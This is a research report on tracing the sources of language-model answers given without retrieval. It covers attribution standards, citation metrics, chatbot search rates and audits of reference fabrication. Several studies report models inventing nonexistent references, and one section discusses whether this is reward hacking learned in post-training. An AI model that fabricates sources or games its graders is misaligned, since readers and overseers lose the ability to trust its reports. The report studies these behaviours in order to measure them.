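# Attributing the answers of language models that retrieve nothing

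## What it means to attribute an answer when nothing was retrieved

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous collection of documents. The model predicts each next word, and the training procedure adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next word more probable. A chatbot built on such a model can answer factual questions closed-book, meaning that the model's input contains the question but no retrieved or supplied passage. The knowledge that the model can recall from its weights (also called parameters) alone is its parametric knowledge.

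Attributing an answer means connecting it to a source. A patient who reads a chatbot's statement about a drug wants a source to check it against. A novelist who recognises their own plot in a chatbot's story wants to know whether the model got it from their novel. Both requests are called attribution, but when a model answers without retrieving anything, they can lead to different documents.

### Answering from weights and answering from passages

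The weights contain no record of which document a fact came from, and the way a model learns facts makes such a record hard to reconstruct. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues continued training partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model whose training data and intermediate stages are public, while inserting passages about invented things, such as a government of Mars. In one version of the experiment, they inserted the same passage ten times, 100 training steps apart, and at every step measured the probability that the model gave to the key phrase in a set of test sentences. The probability jumped after each insertion and then fell as training moved on to other text, but repetition produced a net gain. This suggests that a model learns a fact through many small increases in probability, each of which is partly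 lost as training continues.

Pang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Sourcing*, write the whole process as one probability, P(y | x, E, M, T, θ). This is the chance that model M gives answer y, where x is the user's input, E is any external text added to it, T is the training data and θ is the set of weights that training produced. For a closed-book answer, E is empty, so the training data can affect the answer only through the weights.

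Retrieval-augmented generation fills E with passages fetched by a search component, and the model answers with those passages in its input. For their benchmark in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) cut Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word passages and fetched the 100 best matches for each question. They put the top few (three to five for most of their models) into the prompt, numbered each one, and told the model to cite by number. Anyone checking such an answer has a few candidate sources to read.

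When a model retrieves nothing, the candidate sources for its answer are the whole training corpus, or the whole web. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) had to find the training documents that mention both the subject of a quiz question and its answer. Tagging the people, places and things named in 2.1 terabytes of public text took them about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data, so for that model they could only estimate the number of such documents by scaling up from a smaller public collection.

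### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines the usual standard for attribution, called "attributable to identified sources", or AIS. A statement s meets this standard if the system supplies some part P of a body of text along with s, and an ordinary hearer would affirm the sentence "According to P, s".

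Rashkin and colleagues' running example is the claim that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The passage P gives his date of birth, February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968. It never states his age, but the claim counts as attributable to P because the hearer can do the subtraction. A reply such as "he was 25 years old" can't be judged until the hearer knows from the conversation who "he" is and what time the reply refers to. The study's annotators therefore first decided, without seeing the source, whether they understood the statement, and only then compared it with the passage.

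The standard does not require an attributable statement to be true. If a web page gives Marie Curie's birthplace as Paris, then "Marie Curie was born in Paris" is attributable to that page. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to a separate assessment. A bare closed-book answer fails the standard even if it is true, because it comes with no P. The model, a search tool or a person has to supply one.

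### Supporting evidence and causal sources

AIS covers the kind of attribution the patient wants, but not the kind the novelist wants. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) formally defines both. It calls them corroborative and contributive attribution, but from here on this report uses the plainer names supporting evidence and causal source.

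Let x be the question, y the answer, z the piece of the answer that needs a source, and s a document.

The document s is *supporting evidence* for z if z, read in the context of x and y, logically follows from s. The score is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. Stricter versions accept only a paraphrase or a word-for-word match.

*Causal source.* Let D be the training corpus, and compare the model trained on D with the model that would have resulted from training on D without s. The effect of s is

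log P(y | x, trained on D) − log P(y | x, trained on D without s).

If this is positive, removing the document from training lowers the answer's probability, and s is a causal source.

The documents that support an answer are the same whichever model produced it, and they can include text that no model trained on. Causal sources are specific to one model and can come only from its training data. Training also involves chance, such as the order of the documents, so two runs on identical data give slightly different models. Researchers who measure causes by retraining therefore average over several runs.

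The formula above, like most existing methods, tracks probabilities. Worledge and colleagues also propose a version based on the retrained model's answer. Suppose a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometers. If removing a document would change the reply to "at least 3,000 kilometers", the document counts as a cause, because the new reply does not support the old one. If the reply would change to "3,475,000 meters", the document does not count. The choice between the two versions matters a good deal for well-known facts.

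Other authors use the same terms differently. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, call their subject training data attribution, but their task is to rank documents by how well each supports a response. They trained each model on the documents beforehand, so they knew the documents were in its training data. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) uses attribution to mean identifying the kind of source, that is, whether an answer came from supplied text or from the model's memory. Readers therefore have to check what each score measures.

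The distinction still applies when a model retrieves, but the causal half takes far less compute to test. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) counts a piece of supplied information as influential if the model gives the answer that the information points to and would not give it without that information. Testing a passage in the prompt this way takes one more run of the model, while testing a training document takes another training run. The test can still miss a passage's effect. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) reports that when the weights already hold the fact, they can mask the effect of the passage, so a passage that states the answer outright can get a low score.

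### One sentence and its thousands of sources

Many documents support the closed-book answer "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw". Encyclopaedias, school worksheets, obituaries and Nobel Prize pages all give her birthplace, and any one of them passes the "according to" test.

When a model answers without retrieving anything, many training documents may have contributed to the answer. Kandpal and colleagues counted the relevant training documents for questions in TriviaQA, a standard set of quiz questions, and found between 100 and 100,000 for the typical question. They counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. This overcounts, because when they read a sample of 300 documents, only a third contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% held some relevant information. But even a third of the count would leave a great many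 documents that give a famous person's birthplace.

They also ran the experiment that the causal definition requires, removing whole groups of documents at once. They picked 100 questions from each band of document counts, deleted every relevant document from a public corpus called C4 (about 30% of the corpus), and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. Its accuracy was much lower than that of a model trained on the full corpus on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion. The gap was small on questions that had only a few, since both models did badly on them. So the documents about a well-known fact are jointly a cause of the model's getting it right.

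No single one of these pages need be a cause of the answer. If one Curie biography were removed, thousands of other pages would still make "Warsaw" more likely. Under the output version of the definition, probably no single document is a cause, because a model retrained without it would give the same answer. Under the probability version, thousands of documents might each have a tiny effect, quite possibly smaller than the difference between two training runs on the same data. The forgetting that Chang and colleagues measured makes attribution harder, because a page may have raised the probability of "Warsaw" early in training, with almost none of that increase remaining by the end.

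The best page to show a reader may have had no influence on the model's answer. For example, a museum now occupies the house on Freta Street in Warsaw where Curie was born. If the museum published a detailed, well-sourced page about her birth after the model's training ended, that page would be an excellent citation, but it could not have influenced the answer.

All four combinations of the two properties can occur:

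| | Causal: training without it would have made "Warsaw" less probable | Not causal |
|---|---|---|
| **Supports the answer** | A biography in the training corpus that gives her birthplace and made a measurable difference | The museum's new page, or one more training copy of a biography that changed nothing |
| **Does not support it** | A training document about her schooldays in Warsaw that never mentions her birth, but strengthened the link between her name and the city | A soup recipe |

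The lower left cell surprises people because methods that estimate causes do flag training documents whose content has no bearing on the answer. Worledge and colleagues point out that if a model makes a false statement, deleting an influential but unrelated document doesn't guarantee that the model will stop making it. A developer looking for the statement's origin needs documents that are influential and also contain the false statement.

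Which property matters depends on the use. Answering questions and checking facts require supporting evidence. Paying authors whose work shaped an output requires causal sources, as does confirming that a model no longer draws on data that someone has asked a company to delete. A lawyer who has a model draft a rental contract may want both. The lawyer may worry that the draft borrows from contracts written for another state, which is a question about training documents. The lawyer may also worry about whether the draft complies with local law, and should check it against a collection of statutes updated more often than the model.

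### Citation precision and recall

The two common measures for scoring an answer's citations come from Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claim. Liu and colleagues count every statement about the outside world as a claim that needs a source, even an obvious one such as "The Pope is Catholic".

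Suppose an answer about Marie Curie makes four claims and carries five citations.

- The claim that she was born in Warsaw cites a biography that gives her birthplace and a page about the city's trams.
- The claim that she won Nobel Prizes in 1903 and 1911 cites one page about each prize.
- The claim that she discovered polonium and radium cites a page that mentions only radium.
- The claim that she died in 1934 cites nothing.

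The first two of the four claims have full support, so recall is 2/4, or 50%. The biography counts toward precision, and so do both prize pages, because they fully support their claim together, though neither does alone. The tram page does not count, and neither does the radium page, which leaves its claim only half supported, so precision is 3/5, or 60%. Liu and colleagues combine recall and precision in a harmonic mean called F1, which is about 55% here.

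Their annotators made these judgements by hand. In early 2023, they found a recall of 51.5% and a precision of 74.5% for four commercial search chatbots, even though those systems had retrieved pages to cite. Gao and colleagues automated the scoring with an entailment checker, a model that predicts whether a passage supports a claim.

Neither measure depends on whether the answer is correct, and a 2023 comparison by Gao and colleagues shows that similarly correct answers can have very different citation scores. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, ChatGPT with five retrieved passages scored 40.4 for correctness, 73.6 for citation recall and 72.5 for citation precision. Without passages, it scored 38.3 for correctness. The researchers then attached the best-matching passage they could find to each sentence of those answers, and recall and precision were both 26.7. (The two measures are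 equal when every sentence has exactly one citation.) The attached passage often did not support the sentence as the model had phrased it.

Recall also has a second meaning. Worledge and colleagues call the measure above "coverage" and use "attribution recall" for the share of all qualifying sources that a method finds. This share hardly matters to a reader who wants to confirm Curie's birthplace, since one good page out of thousands is enough. It matters a lot in a scheme that pays authors, because when the method misses sources, their authors go unpaid.

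### Routes to a source, and the access each one needs

*A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) groups the ways of citing sources for an answer into three: the model names its own sources, the system retrieves sources first and answers from them, or the system answers first and searches for sources afterwards. The second can't be used for an answer that was already produced without retrieval. Tracing the answer back to the training data adds several more methods, and in practice people choose among them mostly based on what they have access to.

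| Route | Access needed | What it can yield |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model for its sources | A way to send it questions | Names of works, which someone must then check |
| Search the web or a library for support | The answer text | Supporting evidence |
| Read the model's internal states | The weights | Signs of whether the answer came from memory, but no document |
| Search the training corpus for matching text | The answer text and the corpus | Documents that may support the answer and that the model trained on; candidate causes at most |
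| Compute influence scores, which estimate a document's effect on the answer | The weights and the corpus | Estimated causal sources |
| Train the model to cite, or plant traceable markers in its training data | Control of training | Citations from memory, or a detectable trace of a marked source |
| Retrain without the document | Control of training and the corpus | A direct measurement of cause |

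An ordinary user of a commercial chatbot has access only to the first two rows, and only the developer has access to the last two. Pang and colleagues make a related distinction between methods that work backwards from a finished model and methods that prepare for tracing by inserting markers beforehand. The first kind needs no change to the model but gives only probabilistic results. The second gives firmer identification but requires changing the data or the training, so it can't be used on a model that already exists.

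Most research on attribution has focused on systems that have access to documents. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, reviewed 134 papers on generating text with evidence attached. They counted 126 approaches that use outside sources and 25 parametric ones, which rely on what the model's weights hold (some papers use more than one approach, so the counts add up to more than 134). Of the 25, 18 (72%) only evaluate how unmodified models behave, and the other seven changed the model, its training or its data to improve attribution.

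Schreieder and colleagues ran their search in February 2025, so these counts miss nearly two years of work. They also included only papers whose systems deliberately put references to evidence into the generated text, which excludes most research on estimating which training documents caused an answer. The figure of 25 is therefore a fair measure of how little work had gone into making models cite from memory by early 2025, but not of the work on causal sources.

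## How often chatbots answer without searching, and why it matters

The large commercial chatbots can now search the web, but ChatGPT, the most widely used, probably still gives most of its answers without searching. Although the share of these closed-book answers has probably fallen since mid-2025, their number has probably risen because many more people now use the service.

### When a chatbot searches

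By default, ChatGPT may search the web automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and users can also start a search by hand, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. Search is available on every plan and without an account. In companies and universities, it also depends on the administrator's settings, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* explains.

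When a program calls a model through the programming interface that OpenAI recommends for new software, the model can search only if the developer adds a search tool to the request, and even then it may not. Without that tool, the answer is closed-book unless the developer supplies passages some other way. A model that someone runs on their own computer also searches only if they connect it to a search tool. Studies based on people's web browsing don't capture either kind of use, so they probably miss many closed-book answers.

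Models also differ in how often they search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,000 real user prompts to four models that could search the web. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584, Grok-4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. The operator's standing instructions explain part of this difference. When the researchers gave o4-mini, another OpenAI model, the instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, its searches fell from 634 to 478. That is still more than three times GPT-5.3-chat's 140, so most of the difference comes from the models themselves.

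Searching did not always improve factuality, which an automated judge scored on a scale up to 5. On the prompts where GPT-5.3-chat searched when it could, its answers averaged 3.50 with search and 2.81 with search disabled. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the averages were 3.29 with search and 3.41 without. All four models scored highest on the prompts where they could search but did not. This suggests that they can often detect when their parametric knowledge is enough, though those prompts may have been easier.

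Chatbots sometimes fail to search when they need to. *Look It Up (2025)* tested four models on 288 questions that required up-to-date information. Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped the search on about 6% of them, and GPT-5-mini on 12.5%.

### Why the usage figures disagree

Three firms that serve marketers have published figures for ChatGPT. Semrush analysed more than a billion lines of US browsing records, according to Goodwin's *One in five ChatGPT clicks go to Google*. Similarweb estimated how many answers carry links, and Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Links Out Most On Travel Questions* reports its figures. For *Do Not Force Search in Prompt Tracking*, Graphite tested 100 prompts that ask ChatGPT to compare products or companies, sending each one 100 times. Amani and colleagues, most of them academics, collected conversation logs that users had donated.

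| Source of the figure | What it counts | Whose use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semrush | Queries with search | US browsing panel | 46% in late 2024, 34.5% in February 2026 |
| Similarweb | Answers with at least one link | US desktop users | About 1.3% in June 2025, 6.8% in May 2026 |
| Graphite | Answers with a visible search query or list of results | Comparison prompts, no account | 58% in early August 2026 |
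| Graphite | Answers with citations | The same prompts, 109 logged-in users | 53.4% in April 2026 |
| Amani and colleagues | Turns (a prompt and its reply) with a recorded search | 310 ChatGPT users who donated their logs | 6.1% over the whole period of the logs |

The mix of prompts probably accounts for most of the gap between Graphite's figures and the lower ones. Questions like "What is a good free scheduler?" lead ChatGPT to search the web, but ordinary use includes many other kinds of prompt. Similarweb found links in 22.6% of travel answers but only 4.8% of education answers. According to MediaPost's *Search Fills Gaps For AI Chat Queries*, the most common prompts in Semrush's data include "hola" and a request for a text inviting the neighbours to a barbecue. Many answers written without a search, such as replies to these prompts, need no source.

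A count of links can also miss searches, because OpenAI says only that answers using search "may include citations". It can include links that did not come from a search, too. On 7 May 2026, ChatGPT began turning many brand names into links to the brands' home pages. Profound, which sells tracking of chatbot traffic, found that the share of answers containing a web address rose that day from about 4.5% to between 20% and 24%. If Similarweb's figure for May includes such links, part of its rise came from this change in presentation.

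Being logged in seems to matter less. Graphite's two results are close, although it collected them in different months and used different signs to detect a search.

None of this fully explains why Semrush's 34.5% is so much higher than the 6.1% in the donated logs, since both cover general use. The logs include earlier months, when searches were rarer, and the donors are not a random sample. MediaPost also describes Semrush's figure as the share of queries for which ChatGPT "enabled" search, which may include queries where search was available but ChatGPT did not use it.

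### Share and number

The main evidence that closed-book answers are taking a larger share is the decline Semrush reported in ChatGPT's use of search, from 46% to 34.5%, but this evidence is weak. The monthly share moved between 15% and 66.3% during the study, so the result depends heavily on which months are compared. The 46% starting point is also doubtful. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT growing as a traffic referrer, reshaping search behavior* gives the same figure from an earlier Semrush study, which used global data from the second half of 2024. If Semrush reused that figure, it compared global data with US data. Access to search was also changing. OpenAI opened ChatGPT Search to paying subscribers in October 2024, to free users with accounts that December and to everyone else in February 2025, according to Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*.

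The donated logs are better evidence of the trend, because they record the searches themselves. The share of logged answers that used search rose over time on ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Similarweb's figures also rose over the year, despite a dip from over 6% in October 2025 to about 4.5% by February 2026. Semrush's share fell over the same winter, so that decline was probably real but temporary. However, data from seoClarity, another marketing firm, don't show a recovery in spring. Among US answers to the prompts it tracks, the share with no citation rose from 28% to 48% in March 2026.

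The number of closed-book answers can grow even while their share falls. If we take Similarweb's link rates as a rough proxy for how often ChatGPT searches, the closed-book share of its answers fell from 98.7% to 93.2%. A 6% rise in total answers would offset that drop. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in 2025, Tech Digest reported. By November 2026 it had 1.2 billion active users, 200 million of them added in two months, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. Unless each person now asks far fewer questions, the number of closed-book answers has grown.

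Searches have grown as well. In November 2026, OpenAI's Adam Fry said that ChatGPT's search-like queries had reached roughly a fifth of Google's volume (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). OpenAI counts only questions that send ChatGPT to the web, according to *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* (Southern, 2026), so the figure doesn't show how many answers came from the model's weights alone.

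A chatbot that answers without a new search may still draw on a document the user uploaded or on pages from an earlier search in the conversation, so its answer is not always closed-book. An answer that follows a search can still rely heavily on parametric knowledge. Resoneo's *What ChatGPT pulls, what it shows, what it cites* (2026) examined 493 answers from free accounts. ChatGPT usually ran one search and did not open any of the pages it found. For each ordinary web result, the model typically had a title, an address and about 200 characters of text.

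### Search-enabled models that visited no website

In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 13,929 answers from models that had search switched on. The answers were collected in March and April 2025 on a public site where users put a question to two anonymous models and can vote for the better reply. The site's search section attracts more information-seeking questions than its ordinary chat section, according to *Search Arena (2025)*. For each answer, Strauss and colleagues compared the web pages in the model's search log with the pages the answer cited.

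Overall, 15.6% of the answers came with no site visited, and 30% had no citation. The three model families differed sharply:

| | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Gemini (Google) | Sonar (Perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5,272 | 2,394 | 6,263 |
| No site visited | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| No citation | 25% | 92% | 11% |
| Median sites visited | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median citations | 2 | 0 | 5 |

Strauss and colleagues call it exploitation when a model answers from its training data without crediting anyone. The word seems too strong for some of these answers, since some of the questions involved games and creative writing. The models are well over a year old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products.

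The study's main measure is the attribution gap, the number of relevant pages a model visited but did not cite. For a typical question about current affairs, the researchers estimated a gap of about three pages for both Gemini and Sonar, and 0.18 for GPT-4o. When they compared models on identical questions, each extra page visited added between 0.19 and 0.45 citations, depending on the version of the model. This figure varied more between versions from the same company than between companies. The researchers conclude that the gap depends largely on how a company designs its search system.

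Strauss and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's gap appears small because OpenAI's logs left out pages that the model read but did not cite. 7% of GPT-4o's citations pointed to pages that were not in the log. Either the log omitted pages that the model had visited, or the model wrote those addresses from memory. Strauss and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, but their data cannot rule out the second.

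The same uncertainty affects the 15.6%, because a search may have run without appearing in the log. OpenAI now lets developers request a list of the addresses consulted, which its documentation describes as complete. If it is, a developer can spot a link that did not come from the search.

### Links with no visible search

Someone reading a chatbot's answer usually has no such list. A link is a web address that the interface makes clickable. A model that met an address often enough in training can reproduce it exactly, and the result looks the same as an address copied from a search result. Opening the page doesn't settle the matter, because a remembered address can lead to a real page that supports the claim. (Models also invent references, so some links lead nowhere.)

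Until spring 2026, a link in a ChatGPT answer was a fair sign that the model had searched. Graphite notes that since May, ChatGPT can show links without displaying a search query or a list of results, so it stopped treating links as evidence of a search. Outsiders can't easily tell whether these addresses come from the model's training, a separate component that adds them, or a hidden search. The brand links are also weak evidence for a recommendation. If ChatGPT recommends a free scheduling program and links to its maker's home page, the link helps the reader find the program but does not show that it is better than its rivals.

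Asking the question again with search forced on puts new pages into the model's input and produces a new answer, so it does not reveal where the earlier answer came from. Graphite compared how often ChatGPT named particular brands and products with and without forced search. For prompts that never triggered a search on their own, the rates differed by an average of 20 percentage points, when chance alone would produce about four. The new pages may still support the original answer, and a reader can use them to check it, but they are not its causal sources.

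### Who needs which kind of attribution

Chatbots do not search most often on the topics where readers most need evidence to check an answer. Amani and colleagues found that ChatGPT searched less often for health prompts than for travel prompts, so a patient asking about a drug is less likely to get a source than someone planning a holiday. Similarweb's link rate for health was also below the average for all topics.

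Publishers have an interest in chatbots' answers whether or not the chatbot searches. When a chatbot retrieves their pages, they want credit, visits or payment. Visits are a poor measure of how much a chatbot uses their pages, because people can read the answer without opening its sources. Shi and colleagues found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a recorded visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies record an identifier and a relevance score for every page retrieved, so that publishers and regulators can compare the pages a model used with the pages it credited.

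That record would be empty for a closed-book answer, even if a publisher's articles had shaped the answer through training. Publishers who want payment for that influence need causal sources instead, and so do auditors checking that a model no longer draws on deleted data.

Under European law, the public gets some information about a model's training data, but not about individual answers. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". Under Recital 107, the summary should be broad in scope rather than technically detailed, for example by listing the main data collections and describing the other sources in prose. In the European Commission's July 2025 template, providers list the main datasets and the top 10% of scraped web domains, ranked by the amount of content taken from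 each. Smaller companies can list fewer domains.

Such a summary describes a whole training corpus. A novelist could learn from it that a developer had scraped a website that hosts pirated books, but might not learn whether their own book was taken. The summary also cannot show whether the book influenced a particular story the chatbot wrote. To search for the book, the novelist would need access to the corpus, which outsiders have for only a few models.

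## Asking the model for its own sources

The simplest way to get a source for a closed-book answer is to ask the model for one. An internal citation is a source that the model names from memory. Some internal citations are accurate down to the page numbers and others refer to works that don't exist, and a reader can't tell which is which by looking at them.

### How a model writes a reference

Suppose someone asks a model where Marie Curie was born and requests a source. The model writes the reference the same way it writes the answer, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If x is the question, y the answer and r₁ to rₙ the tokens of the reference, the probability of the whole reference is

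P(r | x, y) = P(r₁ | x, y) × P(r₂ | x, y, r₁) × … × P(rₙ | x, y, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁).

The model might begin with a surname that often appears near Curie's name in bibliographies. It then writes a title that fits the surname and the question, followed by a publisher, a year and perhaps a web address. The model chooses each part to fit what it has already written, so one wrong surname can lead to a complete and plausible reference to a book that does not exist.

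Nothing in this formula refers to a training document, and the model may have learned the fact and the reference from different places. For example, it could have learned Curie's birthplace from school worksheets and the title of Susan Quinn's 1995 biography, *Marie Curie: A Life*, from reading lists. If the model cites the biography, the reader gets a real and probably useful source but doesn't learn which documents shaped the answer.

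*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) gives an example of a made-up reference that combines parts of real ones. Asked for papers on a marketing technique, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cited a nonexistent 2010 journal article by four authors, with volume and page numbers. Two of the surnames come from one real study, the opening of the title comes from another, and the journal's name is real.

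### Famous works are easier to recall

Niimi also tested how a model's recall of a paper depends on the paper's fame. GPT-4.1, without a search tool, suggested five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics, and Niimi checked all 100 by hand. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had at least one wrong detail, and 17 matched none.

Niimi used a paper's citation count, c, as a rough measure of how often its details appear in training data. For the references that matched a real paper, Niimi scored how closely the generated record resembled the true one, with 1 meaning practically identical. The fitted line was

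similarity ≈ 0.129 + 0.088 ln c,

so a tenfold increase in citations adds about 0.2 to the score. An S-shaped curve fitted to the same data had its midpoint at about 90 citations. Niimi also puts the start of near-perfect recall at 1,248 citations, but this is simply the lowest count among the near-perfect records in a small sample. The paper that introduced retrieval-augmented generation had over 12,000 citations, and GPT-4.1 still got its year and venue wrong.

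Titles and first authors became accurate at fairly low citation counts, but co-authors and journal names stayed mostly wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations, probably because few texts apart from reference lists spell them out. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) analysed 8,829 references from 38 models and reported that recall improves with model size and with how common the topic is.

This dependence on fame biases models toward naming well-known sources. Algaba and colleagues had GPT-4o generate references for 10,000 papers without retrieval. Only 40–50% of the references existed, and about 90% of those were among the most-cited 10% of papers in their field (as summarized by Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026, in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*). A model that learned a fact from an obscure page will therefore tend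 to cite something better known.

### Why models rarely decline

Whether a model that can't recall a reference answers that it has none or fabricates one seems to depend on post-training, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to 12 open-weight models, some with post-training and some without. The fabrication rate was 4.8% without post-training and 56.7% with it.

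Naboulsi then changed only the prompt. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models and reduced it in the three base models, which had no post-training. The two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. A fourth base model, added later, fabricated more when asked for citations, and the difference across the enlarged set of 15 models was 41.5 percentage points.

One possible cause of fabricated sources is reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well on a stand-in for the real goal. If the people or programs that grade answers during training prefer answers with many sources and don't check the sources, training rewards fabrication. Naboulsi considers this possible but unproven. A model that has learned to do what users ask would behave the same way, and fabrication was not concentrated on the questions where reward hacking should have made it most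 common.

### Four ways an internal citation can fail

When a model says that Curie was born in Warsaw and cites a source, the citation can fail in four ways:

- The work does not exist. The model cites an article about Curie's childhood that nobody wrote, or a web address that never led to a page. This is a fabricated reference.
- The work exists, but the details are wrong. The model cites Quinn's biography with the wrong year or an invented co-author.
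- The work exists but does not support the claim. The model cites a real history of radium research that never mentions Curie's birthplace.
- The work supports the claim but did not teach it to the model. Quinn's biography gives her birthplace, but the training data contained only its title.

A reader who wants supporting evidence needs to know whether the reference exists, whether its details are right, and whether the work supports the claim. A catalogue search can usually reveal a fabricated reference or a wrong detail, but someone has to read the work to find out whether it supports the claim. Anyone who wants the causal source needs to know whether the model learned the claim from that work, which requires evidence about training.

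The last failure can also occur with retrieval. Rao and colleagues report that Wallat and colleagues found up to 57% of citations in retrieval-augmented answers were "post-rationalized", meaning the model answered from memory and then cited a retrieved document that happened to match.

### How often the references are fabricated

Early counts of fabricated references were high. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked the 636 references by hand. 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were to works that did not exist. Of the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had substantive errors.

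Zuccon, Koopman and Shaik (2023), in *ChatGPT Hallucinates when Attributing Answers*, asked ChatGPT for answers with supporting references. About half the answers were at least partly correct, but only 14% of the references existed. Even the real references often did not support the answers, so a correct answer was a poor guide to the quality of its references.

The 2026 audits cover many more models. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 areas of computer science. Their software searched for each title in bibliographic databases and on the web, and rejected the reference if it found no title more than 90% similar. It rejected half of the 331,809 references. The rejection rate ranged from 14.23% for DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B.

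These headline figures combine runs with search and step-by-step reasoning both off and runs with both on. With both off, the figures ranged from 14.68% to 95.27% and averaged 52.65%. With both on, the average was 54.78%. This does not show that search is useless, because the researchers used an intermediary service whose settings may not have given the models their makers' full search tools.

The prompt also required an exact number of references and ruled out an empty list, so the results measure what models do when they cannot decline. The share of invalid references rose from 27.61% for those dated 2000 to 98.75% for those dated 2025.

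*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, March 2026) reports on ten small and mid-range models without retrieval, which produced 69,557 references in four academic fields. The share that Naser classed as fabricated ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Naser scored each reference from 0 to 100 on how well its title, authors and year matched a database record, and counted anything below 80 as fabricated. The rates depend heavily on this threshold. Lowering it to 65 reduces the overall rate from 41.7% to 17.4% and narrows the range across models to between 9.3% and 23.8%.

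The lower threshold seems to be the more accurate test of whether a work exists. Another model with web search checked 75 of the references that scored between 65 and 79 and found that 71 were real.

However, the published totals seem to include prompts in which the models only had to pick papers from a supplied list, so they probably make recall look better than it was. On prompts that asked for references from memory, the rates at the strict threshold were 55.0% for "seminal" works and 74.1% for recent ones, well above the overall 41.7%.

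Naser also argues that models fabricate references only when asked for citations, since 3,030 control answers contained no references. But the control prompts told the models not to cite, so this result is weak evidence of what models do when a prompt doesn't mention citations.

### What newer models get right and wrong

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, provide the best evidence on recent models. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked each model for a complete replacement, including a PubMed number or a DOI (a permanent code that identifies a publication). The models came out between March 2023 and May 2026, and none could search the web.

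Across all models, 55.4% of responses named a work that the researchers could not find, and only 14.9% were correct in every field checked. The five models from 2026 did better, fabricating a work in 35.3% of responses and getting every field right in 31.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, partly because it declined to give a reference 52.1% of the time. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were fabricated. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate model overall, but only 54.6% of its responses were correct in every field.

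Most of the wrong details were in the author lists. Among references to a real paper with a working identifier, the journal was right in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. The model typically gave the correct first author and made up the others, which fits Niimi's finding that models learn first authors before co-authors. The years were far more reliable than in Niimi's sample, perhaps because a model that has memorized a paper's identifier has also memorized the rest of the paper's record unusually well.

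These rates do not cover models released since May 2026. The improvement among the 2026 models suggests that newer ones fabricate less, but Naser found that Claude Haiku 4.5 did somewhat worse than Haiku 3.5 at both thresholds.

Even models that can search often get reference details wrong. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked three search-enabled models for full reference entries for 931 papers, giving them each paper's title and authors. Only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct, and accuracy on individual fields was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones. The researchers conclude that the models still relied heavily on memory. When the models revised their entries against official records in a separate step, 78.3% were entirely correct.

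The studies differ in which failures they can detect:

| Study | Web search | Detects works that do not exist | Detects wrong details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niimi | Off | Yes | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues | Off in about half the runs | Yes | No, apart from badly wrong titles |
| Naser | Off | Yes | Partly, since wrong authors or years lower the score |
| Topaz and colleagues | Off | Yes | Yes |
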